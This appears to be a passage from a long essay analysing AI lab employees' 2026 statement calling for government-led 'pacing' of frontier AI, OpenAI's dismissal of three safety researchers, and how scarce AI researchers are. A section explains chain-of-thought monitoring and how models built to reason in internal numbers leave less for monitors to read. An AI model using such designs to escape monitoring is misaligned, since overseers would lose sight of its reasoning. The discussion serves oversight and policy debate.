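This vagueness was partly deliberate. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the drafters for writing "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", which let people sign whether or not they thought the time to act had come. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, helped choose the term. The signatories disagreed widely in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping",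 and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many lab employees wanted the option of a slowdown, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a slowdown to happen.

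### Why they turned to the government

Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented scores for two labs. Higher scores are better, and the first number in each cell is Lab A's.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lab A and Lab B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so they both race and score 2, although both would prefer to slow down together and score 3.

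OpenAI's staff had an easier problem in November 2023, because leaving became the best choice for each of them once enough others seemed likely to go. A lab with the scores above should race even if it is certain that its rival will slow down, so reassurance does not help. A penalty would. If a lab that races is caught with probability d and then loses F points, slowing down is the better choice when

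d × F > 1

Any penalty above 1 is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but it has to exceed 4 if they catch only one in four. This is a good reason to want both "technical and governance tools", because deterring racing requires the ability to detect it and the authority to punish it.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the AI lab Thinking Machines, was more hopeful about voluntary action. He signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and he wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. That could work if the labs fear an uncontrolled race enough. Suppose racing against a lab that has slowed down scores only 2.5 instead of 4, because the racer might cause a disaster. Each lab would then prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, so common knowledge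 would be valuable. Whether the labs need outside enforcement or mostly need to trust one another depends on how much their leaders fear the consequences of winning the race, which is hard to judge from outside.

### How many signed, and who

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories on the first day. The count soon reached 1,171 and passed 1,200 the next day. Willison later recorded 1,324, and a later version of the Pacing the Frontier site lists 1,386.

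Signatories had to verify their jobs with a company email address or other proof of employment, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement. A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The same copy counts 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Slightly later that day, Andrew Trask compared the totals with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, in figures that Zvi reproduces (the headcounts here are rounded):

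| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | About 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | About 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | About 10,200 | 199 |

The share of each lab's employees who signed is uncertain because estimates of headcount differ. Huxiu estimated that about one in four Anthropic employees had signed, which implies a headcount less than half of LinkedIn's figure. Tetley (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. An organisation chart by Palazzolo, updated in mid-July, still showed roughly 4,500. LinkedIn's total for OpenAI is more than twice that, perhaps because anyone can list a company as their employer.

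If OpenAI had 4,500 employees, Trask's 350 signatories were 7.8 percent of them, not 3.3 percent. Either share is far below the 97 percent who signed the November 2023 letter, though 350 is nearly half of that letter's 747 signatories.

Each signature is more informative than in 2023 because a smaller share of employees signed. When more than 90 percent of a company has not signed, employees don't stand out by not signing. Anthropic may be an exception, since its chief executive signed and its staff signed at about three times OpenAI's rate, by Trask's figures. Its employees may have been more worried, or more willing to agree with their boss in public.

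Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. Sutskever, who by then ran the lab Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed after the first day. The signatories therefore included both Pachocki, who resigned over Altman's dismissal in 2023, and Sutskever, who voted for it. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the right-to-warn letter in 2024, also signed. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that staff of Musk's xAI were conspicuously absent.

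### Pressure on employers, or a position they shared

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic mentioned its own research from June. Google had not responded to CNN's request for comment, and Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

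Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the organisers, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026). It is unclear who had the idea first or how much of the text came from management, but OpenAI's part in the drafting suggests that the statement was not aimed at the company.

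Under the rule p × L > C, an employer can give in without facing any threat if C is negative, meaning that it gains by agreeing. That seems to describe OpenAI and Anthropic quite well. The statement committed them to nothing, and any government action would bind their rivals too. Staff may still have had some influence, but through persuasion rather than threat, and on executives who mostly agreed with them. More than a thousand signatures gave those executives a good occasion to take a public position and made it somewhat awkward to retreat from it later.

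On the day the statement came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in the Wall Street Journal that argued nearly the opposite. Meta's chief scientist and about 60 other employees signed the statement anyway. They had no threat to make and no request that Meta could grant, and there is no sign that Zuckerberg changed his mind.

A commenter on Zvi's post thought the whole approach was mistaken, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, whereas this one was meant to change US policy. The commenter compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little political influence despite having built them. Another commenter, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such statements are useful because they make it easier for officials to justify acting.

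Both readers may be right, but the first noticed something odd. The signatories had far more leverage over their employers than over the president, yet they asked their employers for nothing. They could have demanded, for instance, that each lab publish how much of its AI research it had automated, or let outside evaluators watch its training runs. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did call for more transparency about training and internal use of AI, but only in his personal comments. Some signatories, probably including the executives, would surely not have signed a statement that made demands of management.

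### Objections and replies

Zuckerberg found it strange that so many people building AI talk about doom. According to Huxiu's summary of his article, he thought the truly dangerous idea was that AI is safe only if very few people control it. The two texts appeared on the same day, so he cannot have been answering the final list of signatories, but his objection applies to them. An institution able to slow every lab in the world would have enormous power, and the signatories did not say who should control it.

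Some of them took this worry seriously. Sutskever wrote that pacing has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". McCoy promised to fight any permanent pause and hoped for a world with many powerful AIs instead of one. Wolfe wanted democratic processes, not individual labs, to decide the pace of progress. These aims are sensible, but they do not yet include a plan for how pacing would work, and Zuckerberg could reasonably answer that the plan is what matters.

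Others suspected the leading labs of self-interest. Huxiu quotes a Hacker News commenter who noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had just topped the rankings and asked whether the American labs wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. Staff could also gain from such rules, since much of their wealth is in their employers' stock.

Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means steering regulation to one's own benefit. His best evidence against the charge was that he promised outside evaluators permanent access to his company before his rivals did. Whether the charge is fair also depends on what the rules would be. A limit on how fast the most advanced models improve would hurt the leaders most and give everyone else time to catch up, while expensive licences and audits would make it harder to catch up. The signatories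 asked for neither, so the charge can't be settled from their statement.

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, makes the broader complaint that the statement is less opposed than it looks to a letter published four days earlier. In that letter, 25 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, supported AI models that anyone can download and modify. Scott argues that the letter would spread AI through the whole economy, and the statement would make a few frontier labs indispensable for defining its dangers and writing the rules. OpenAI's behaviour fits this reading, since it signed the letter and endorsed the statement. Laura Weidinger of Google, another signatory of the statement, wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Scott's complaint still stands, though, because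 neither she nor Wolfe proposed changing who owns the labs.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, thought the signatories were too timid. He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", arguing that AI also has the potential to kill everyone. He would have written that society may need the option to stop. Zvi preferred Soares's wording but thought "stop" would have driven away many signatories.

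### From August to December 2026

The executives went further than the statement in September. Pachocki argued for slowing AI research, as Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, reported. Days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab would give a team from a third-party evaluator such as METR the same kind of access as its employees.
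- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

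President Trump rejected an AI slowdown on 13 September. He blamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026) and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that his allies considered the executives' fears overblown or self-serving. His position contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

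Trump rejected an actual slowdown, which the staff had not requested in July. But a president who thinks the dangers are imaginary has little reason to prepare for them, and by early December his administration seems not to have backed the international effort the staff wanted.

Anthropic carried out part of Amodei's plan. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* that in October the company gave six METR researchers employee-level access and kept no veto over what they publish. At OpenAI, Altman explained to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, although The Information, in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, doubted that the labs would easily agree on one.

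*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. The same month, Representative Lori Trahan expanded her FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would set minimum national rules, to cover the dangers of AI improving itself. Neither the California proposals nor the bill had yet become law.

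Outside the labs, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a detailed design for a pacing tool. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, that auditors check the figures, and that the companies then shift computing away from making models more capable. In the paper's example, that work falls from 64 percent of a lab's computing to 19 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent a disaster. The audits would provide a way to tell whether a rival is racing, which the signatories had noticed was missing.

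The July statement's clearest influence was on vocabulary. Amodei took his title from it and linked to it, and Larsen and Dean describe their plan as a way of "pacing the frontier". Its effect on decisions is harder to trace. Amodei attributed his change of mind to the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI and to the Hugging Face incident. He did not cite his employees' views as a reason, and he had signed the statement himself. Hashim and colleagues connect the growing alarm in November to a report on how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own work. The same events would probably have pushed executives and lawmakers in this direction without the statement, though perhaps more slowly and with less confidence that researchers at rival labs agreed.

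Amodei published a second essay at the start of December, proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, so the proposal will reach a different Congress from the one in office when the staff signed. Trump could still veto any law it passes.

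## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, about two months after the publication of the July statement, for which Wang had helped choose the word "pacing". The company accused all three of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. OpenAI's staff had won the return of a dismissed chief executive within five days in November 2023, but the three researchers were in a much weaker position.

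### What the three worked on

Much of their work concerned whether people can monitor an AI model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and a person or another model can read those steps for signs of deception. This works only while the steps are readable and reflect how the model reaches its answer. A lab can build a model that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which may improve performance but leaves less for a monitor to read.

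Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published on 8 October. Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why the reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, the third-party evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour, worked on the same investigation and led talks with other companies about keeping models monitorable. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

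These jobs required Korbak and Balesni to talk to people outside OpenAI. An investigator needs to know how a company's systems work, and a lab can hardly reassure its rivals that it is not moving to unreadable reasoning without revealing something about its designs, which are among the things it most wants to keep secret. The researchers' work therefore took them close to the limits of OpenAI's secrecy rules, whether or not they crossed them.

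### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak and tried to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. That month its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

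The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its initial story did not name the three researchers, but the paper later identified them using anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI told the Journal that the researchers had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". The researchers say they did not tell the press about their dismissal, and they said nothing in public for a week.

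Their letter came out on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next morning that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported.

### The two accounts

The table sets the researchers' letter and social media posts against OpenAI's statements and the reports of its inquiry.

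| Issue | OpenAI's side | The researchers' side |
|---|---|---|
| Article about Astra | It reportedly suspected a leak of design details. | They were not the source and do not know who was. |
| Korbak's contact with METR | Korbak says a manager gave this as the reason. OpenAI has not confirmed it. | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies of the time. |
| Balesni's contact with other organisations | OpenAI has not described it in public. | Board members and executives knew about his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material. |
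| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason. | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
| A board-level memo | OpenAI has made no public accusation. | Staff rumours accuse them of sharing it. Nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. |
| Motive | The dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. | Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests. |

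The researchers' firmest denial concerns the article in The Information. They wrote that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their own attempts to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, but OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, not of talking to a reporter. An employee could tell an outside researcher more than the rules allowed without contacting the press, so OpenAI could have a case even if the denial is true. Balesni's statement that he removed sensitive details is a better answer to the charge, though he and OpenAI may disagree about which details were sensitive.

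OpenAI's position on whether the dismissals involved METR is unclear. Korbak says the head of safety told him in person, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to Fortune. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays a spokesperson's comment to TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of it.

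Wang's account should be the easiest to check. If she asked the IT department to remove her access and told the executive about the email, both messages probably still exist. Opening one email by mistake and reporting it at once would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone. However, OpenAI says it found a "pattern of misconduct", so it may have had other reasons it did not give her.

All three had posted on X in September about safety or the need to pace AI development. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation because, by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, had also argued for slower AI research. Korbak and Balesni differed from their colleagues much more in their contact with outsiders than in their opinions. Balesni has also said that OpenAI dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations".

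OpenAI may therefore be right that it did not punish anyone for raising concerns, even if the researchers sincerely believe they lost their jobs for doing safety work. They disagree mostly about whether the company had authorised that work in the form it took. Korbak and Balesni say they followed the company's norms as they stood, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". In the statement quoted by CBS News, OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

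Outsiders cannot determine whether OpenAI singled out critics, because the company has not disclosed what information was involved and did not tell TechCrunch which policies the three broke. The best test would be whether colleagues shared similar information with outsiders and kept their jobs, but that is also unknown. Some of the Signal messages are presumably unrecoverable. The use of disappearing messages proves little, since people also use them out of ordinary caution. Sutskever had used disappearing email for his 2023 memo.

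By 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of the dismissals. Altman's dismissal, by contrast, led to the WilmerHale inquiry. A similar review could answer most of these questions without publishing OpenAI's secrets if the reviewers could see the surviving messages and compare the three with their colleagues.

### What the letter asked for

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They made three recommendations, about how OpenAI should treat outside auditors, its models and its remaining staff, but did not ask for their jobs back.

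The researchers' first request was that OpenAI keep its promise to place third-party auditors inside the company. On 12 September, Altman had committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing auditors' access. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. The usefulness of those contracts depends on their terms, for which Anthropic's no-veto arrangement with METR is a good standard.

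The researchers' second recommendation was that OpenAI and its rivals avoid any development that makes frontier models harder to monitor, for as long as the companies rely on monitoring for safety. They quoted Pachocki's description of this kind of monitoring as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI said it agreed with the spirit of the recommendation and was investing heavily in the problem. It added that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry.

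OpenAI's reply did not make the more difficult commitment the researchers were asking for, which was to give up performance gains that come from making models less readable. A company can spend a great deal on monitoring research and still release a less readable model because it performs better. OpenAI's point about the rest of the industry is fair, since a lab that held back alone could lose ground to its rivals. But Balesni had been trying to solve this problem through his talks with other companies, so OpenAI had dismissed the person leading part of the work it said was needed.

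Finally, the researchers asked OpenAI to protect open discussion between its safety staff and outside groups, and to state clearly how employees may work with those groups. In an internal memo, a research leader supported all three recommendations and assured staff that OpenAI had always encouraged people to raise concerns. That assurance does little to help an employee decide whether to answer a message from METR. She needs to know what she may discuss, through which channels, and with whose permission.

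OpenAI gave up very little by agreeing in general terms, because Altman had already promised the auditors and nobody had asked the company to reverse the dismissals or publish its evidence.

### How colleagues responded

Wang wanted her former colleagues to act. She wrote that she feared the three would not be the last unless "the employees take a stand now against this kind of maneuver." The letter ends with a version of the slogan that staff had posted for Altman in 2023, "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

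Forlini describes a debate inside the company and on social media. The letter was partly an answer to rumours among staff, and the researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Management probably would not have sent a memo denying retaliation unless someone had been upset. This was clearly not a repeat of November 2023, since a threat to resign by most of the company could not have stayed secret, but outsiders would find a private objection or a quiet resignation much harder to detect.

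Even a public resignation would have been hard to interpret, because someone who left in October might have been planning to go for months. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cites a Business Insider count of twelve executives who had already left OpenAI in 2026. Repeated reshuffles had also frustrated the staff.

The company was also far larger than in 2023, when most employees must have dealt with Altman or at least heard him speak regularly. By mid-2026 it had at least 4,500 employees, many of whom had probably never met Korbak, Wang or Balesni. The 394 people who signed the pacing statement were perhaps the researchers' most likely supporters, but they made up less than 9 percent of the staff.

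In 2023 employees and investors believed OpenAI might collapse without Altman. The three researchers may also be hard to replace, since Korbak knew the METR investigation in detail and Balesni had built relationships with other labs. But their absence mostly hurts safety work, and OpenAI had already decided it could manage without them. Colleagues would have had to threaten to leave too to change that decision.

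The rule p × L > C can be used to estimate how many safety researchers would have had to threaten to resign to get the dismissals reversed. Suppose management thought that a reversal would weaken its secrecy rules and cost it $100 million in leaked designs, that each resignation would cost it $2 million, and that there was a one in four chance the researchers would carry out their threat. More than 200 of them would then have had to make it. That is about half the number of OpenAI employees who signed the pacing statement, which put nobody's job at risk. These figures are invented, but a company that sees a dismissal as a security matter will generally expect reversing it to be expensive.

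Employees' financial interests also favoured management this time. Altman's dismissal had endangered a share sale, but losing three safety researchers did not obviously endanger anyone's stock. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A staff revolt over safety could have made investors nervous, so employees hoping to sell their shares had a reason to keep objections private.

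Defending the three in public also carried a legal risk that defending Altman had not. In 2023, staff could call the board incompetent without revealing secrets. A colleague who wanted to show that Korbak's messages to METR were normal might have had to describe confidential material, exposing themselves to the same accusation. Anyone who had exchanged similar messages had even more reason to avoid the security team's attention. California's whistleblower law would not obviously have helped, because it does not cover conversations with an outside researcher.

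The secrecy of the dispute also made it harder for staff to know whom to support. In 2023, OpenAI's board gave almost no reasons for dismissing Altman, and staff concluded that it had none. Management also gave few details in 2026, but it had a defensible reason, since a company cannot easily explain which design details leaked without leaking them again. Murati was the first to sign the 2023 letter, but in 2026 the leaders whom staff might have followed sided with management. The head of safety dismissed Korbak, and a research leader defended the decision.

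### Colleagues who may have believed the company

Many employees may have thought that OpenAI was right. They could have known things about the investigation that outsiders did not. A few weeks earlier, the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met had also reminded them why security matters. Disappearing messages about model designs would then have looked bad even to people who had nothing against safety research.

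Safety staff also had their own reasons to want strict rules. Achiam had warned in 2024 that colleagues would shut out safety researchers they could not trust with secrets. A colleague who accepted that argument could support all three of the letter's recommendations and still think the dismissals were justified. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, similarly, that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

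A lack of visible protest therefore cannot show how many employees agreed with the company and how many were afraid. An anonymous survey of safety staff could show this if it asked separately whether they thought the dismissals were fair and whether they had reduced their own contact with outsiders. The second question would matter even if nearly everyone thought the dismissals were fair.

### How unclear rules weaken staff

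Even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, and each had knowingly broken a rule, their colleagues would still have learned that contact with outside safety groups can get them dismissed, but not which kinds of contact. Researchers who cannot tell which conversations are forbidden will avoid some permitted ones too.

A small risk per conversation adds up quickly for people whose jobs involve many of them. If a researcher thinks each informal exchange with an evaluator carries a 1 percent chance of dismissal, and she has one a week for 50 weeks, the chance that she loses her job that year is

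1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 percent

Few people would accept that. She could ask for written approval every time, send everything through lawyers or find safer work. An auditor with formal access to OpenAI's systems would still see the documents, but an engineer might no longer tell the auditor that the interesting problem is in a different set of logs.

Staff also need these conversations in order to act together across companies. The signatories of the July statement came from several rival labs and had to learn that others shared their view. Balesni's proposed limits on unreadable designs needed even more contact, because each lab would want assurance about what the others were building. If only senior executives can safely talk to outsiders, employees at different labs will find it much harder to discover that they agree, or to organise anything their executives have not approved.

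Vague rules give management another advantage, even if unintended. If many people break a rule in small ways, the company can choose whom to punish. It may act in good faith and pick the worst offenders, but an employee considering organising a petition cannot be sure of that, and has to consider whether someone might go through her old messages afterwards.

A strict rule would do less damage than a vague one. OpenAI could, for example, ban Signal for work, name the organisations that staff may talk to and require a record of each approval. Researchers would lose some freedom but would know which conversations were safe, and the company could show exactly which rule someone had broken. OpenAI maintains that its policies were already clear. But in 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside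 researchers. Two and a half years later, the company and its safety researchers still disagreed about what staff were allowed to share.

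## How scarce AI researchers are and whether automation weakens their hand

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and evidently expected to manage without them. A year earlier, AI companies were offering a few other researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each. Some researchers can be far harder to replace than others at the same lab, and AI agents are now making some easier to replace and possibly others harder.

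### A market for very few people

Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, attributes AI researchers' power to supply and demand. An accomplished technologist had once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown since, but very few people could advance the frontier, and labs could not quickly find more because the relevant doctorates take years. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year.

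Pay then rose very fast. Curi reports that competition for hires in 2025 drove packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and in May 2026 Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* described billion-dollar packages. These sums usually include years of stock, so they are not directly comparable with annual pay. They are still better evidence of scarcity than one technologist's guess about 100 people, because no company would pay that much for someone it could quickly replace. The most sought-after researchers also get favourable vesting schedules, which make it cheaper to leave, and wide freedom to argue about AI in public.

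Other employees are in a much weaker position in the job market. Steinhorn reports that Google DeepMind's managers worry so much about losing researchers that the lab has had no layoffs in years. Training replacements is hard there because a new model may supersede the old one before a recruit has finished learning it. But Lovely recalls that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. The company seems to have managed without them fairly easily.

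Leverage can be concentrated in a few employees. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 4,500 employees. Losing each of the 50 most important would cost it $200 million, and losing each of the others would cost it $1 million. The 50 account for $10 billion of a possible loss of $14.45 billion, so about 1 percent of the staff hold more than two thirds of the leverage, and their threat to quit would matter more than a letter from everyone else.

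However, an employer can buy off 50 people more easily than 4,500. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they were increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Scarcity reliably raises researchers' pay, but it changes company policy less reliably, since management can usually offer money instead.

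Curi nevertheless argues in an October 2026 article that elite researchers have become nearly as influential in the AI debate as Altman or Amodei. She says any deal the labs strike with the government or each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. That complaint is secondhand and comes from one side of the argument, and a White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner.

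Curi also describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, which employees of most companies would be afraid to do. She reports no change at Anthropic as a result, so the episode is better evidence that these researchers can speak freely than that the company acts on what they say.

### From 770 employees to about 4,500

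OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023 and about 4,500 in 2026. Even if nobody from 2023 had left, more than 80% of the 2026 staff would have joined after the crisis. Most of the 2026 staff have therefore never taken part in a successful revolt and were not there when colleagues decided whom to trust.

A 97 percent signature rate would now require about 4,365 names and leave 135 people who had not signed. In 2023 only about two dozen had not signed, and they must have felt conspicuous. A group of 135 is large enough for its members to find one another and spend time together, so social pressure would probably do less to get people to sign.

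Each employee would also find it harder to predict what the others would do. In the coordination example from 2023, Microsoft's offer made leaving worthwhile for an employee who expected more than 25 percent of her colleagues to go. Twenty-five percent was 193 people then and would be 1,125 now, most of whom she would never have met.

Finding new jobs for everyone would be even harder. At the rate Microsoft expected to pay in 2023, hiring 4,500 employees would cost $146 billion, which hardly any company could commit to over a weekend. Many of the newer employees presumably work in sales, support and administration, and a rival lab short of researchers would have little reason to hire them all.

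Growth matters less if a small group holds most of the leverage. Fifty researchers can still meet in one room and ask each other directly whether they would follow through. But they would lack the wide support that made the 2023 letter look like the will of the whole company, and management could more easily dismiss them as a faction.

### A job at a rival keeps the work going

An offer from a rival makes an employee's threat to leave credible. It also means that leaving would hurt the employer more, because the rival would gain some of what the employer loses. For the same reason, moving to a rival is a poor way to slow AI development or stop a particular use of it.

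Suppose Lab A expects to reach a milestone in June and Lab B expects to reach it in September. If a certain team moved from Lab A to Lab B, Lab A would reach the milestone two months later and Lab B would reach it two months earlier.

| What the team does | Lab A reaches the milestone | Lab B reaches the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at Lab A | June | September |
| Leaves the field | August | September |
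| Joins Lab B | August | July |

If the team leaves the field, Lab A still reaches the milestone first, but two months late. Joining Lab B would delay the milestone by only one month but make Lab A lose the race. A researcher who wants her boss to change a policy therefore has more leverage if she threatens to join a competitor. If she mainly wants AI to advance more slowly, leaving the field would work better, though she would have to give up far more to carry out that threat.

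After Google's staff protested against Project Maven and the company let the contract lapse, the data company Palantir took over the work. According to Lovely, the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. Lovely's answer to the problem of work moving elsewhere is that staff at the other suppliers have leverage too, and that one success sets an example for them. This depends on those staff objecting, which is less likely among people who chose to work for a defence contractor.

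Senior people who leave also tend to found their own companies. The Brookings commentary traces this pattern to 1957, when eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor and started Fairchild Semiconductor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, in part because they wanted to treat safety differently. According to Hunt (2026), in *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up*, Jeff Dean left Google to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and the start-up aims to automate scientific research.

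Founders can set their own rules from the start, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests that this can matter a great deal. But every new lab adds a competitor, and the signatories of the July statement blamed competition for making it hard to slow down. Founders also need computing power. According to the Brookings commentary, training one model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and company leaders control those budgets. Researchers who leave a lab usually end up depending on other executives or on investors.

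### What happened to labs that lost senior people

The evidence on how much departures slow a lab is poor. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Hunt reports that all eight researchers who wrote it have now left Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google is still one of the leading labs, so even these researchers turned out to be replaceable in the long run. But they left over several years, which gave Google time to replace each of them.

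OpenAI has a similar record. It lost Sutskever and Leike in 2024, and by October 2026 twelve executives had left that year, yet it went on to build GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Departures from Musk's lab xAI were so frequent in February 2026 that Axios (2026) joked about the difficulty of keeping up with them. By May, xAI had become part of SpaceX, which was among the companies with a classified Pentagon agreement. The agreement shows that a customer still wanted what the company sold, but it doesn't show whether the company's research had slowed.

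Google DeepMind is the best candidate for a lab that was hurt by losing staff. Its employees partly blamed its troubles in the summer of 2026 on the loss of colleagues. But people also leave because a project is going badly, so the delays to its models may have caused some of the departures.

None of these cases shows how fast the lab would have moved if the people who left had stayed. A company can keep releasing better models and still be six months behind where it would have been. And none of them involved nearly everyone leaving at once, which is what OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

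### What selling shares does to the tie

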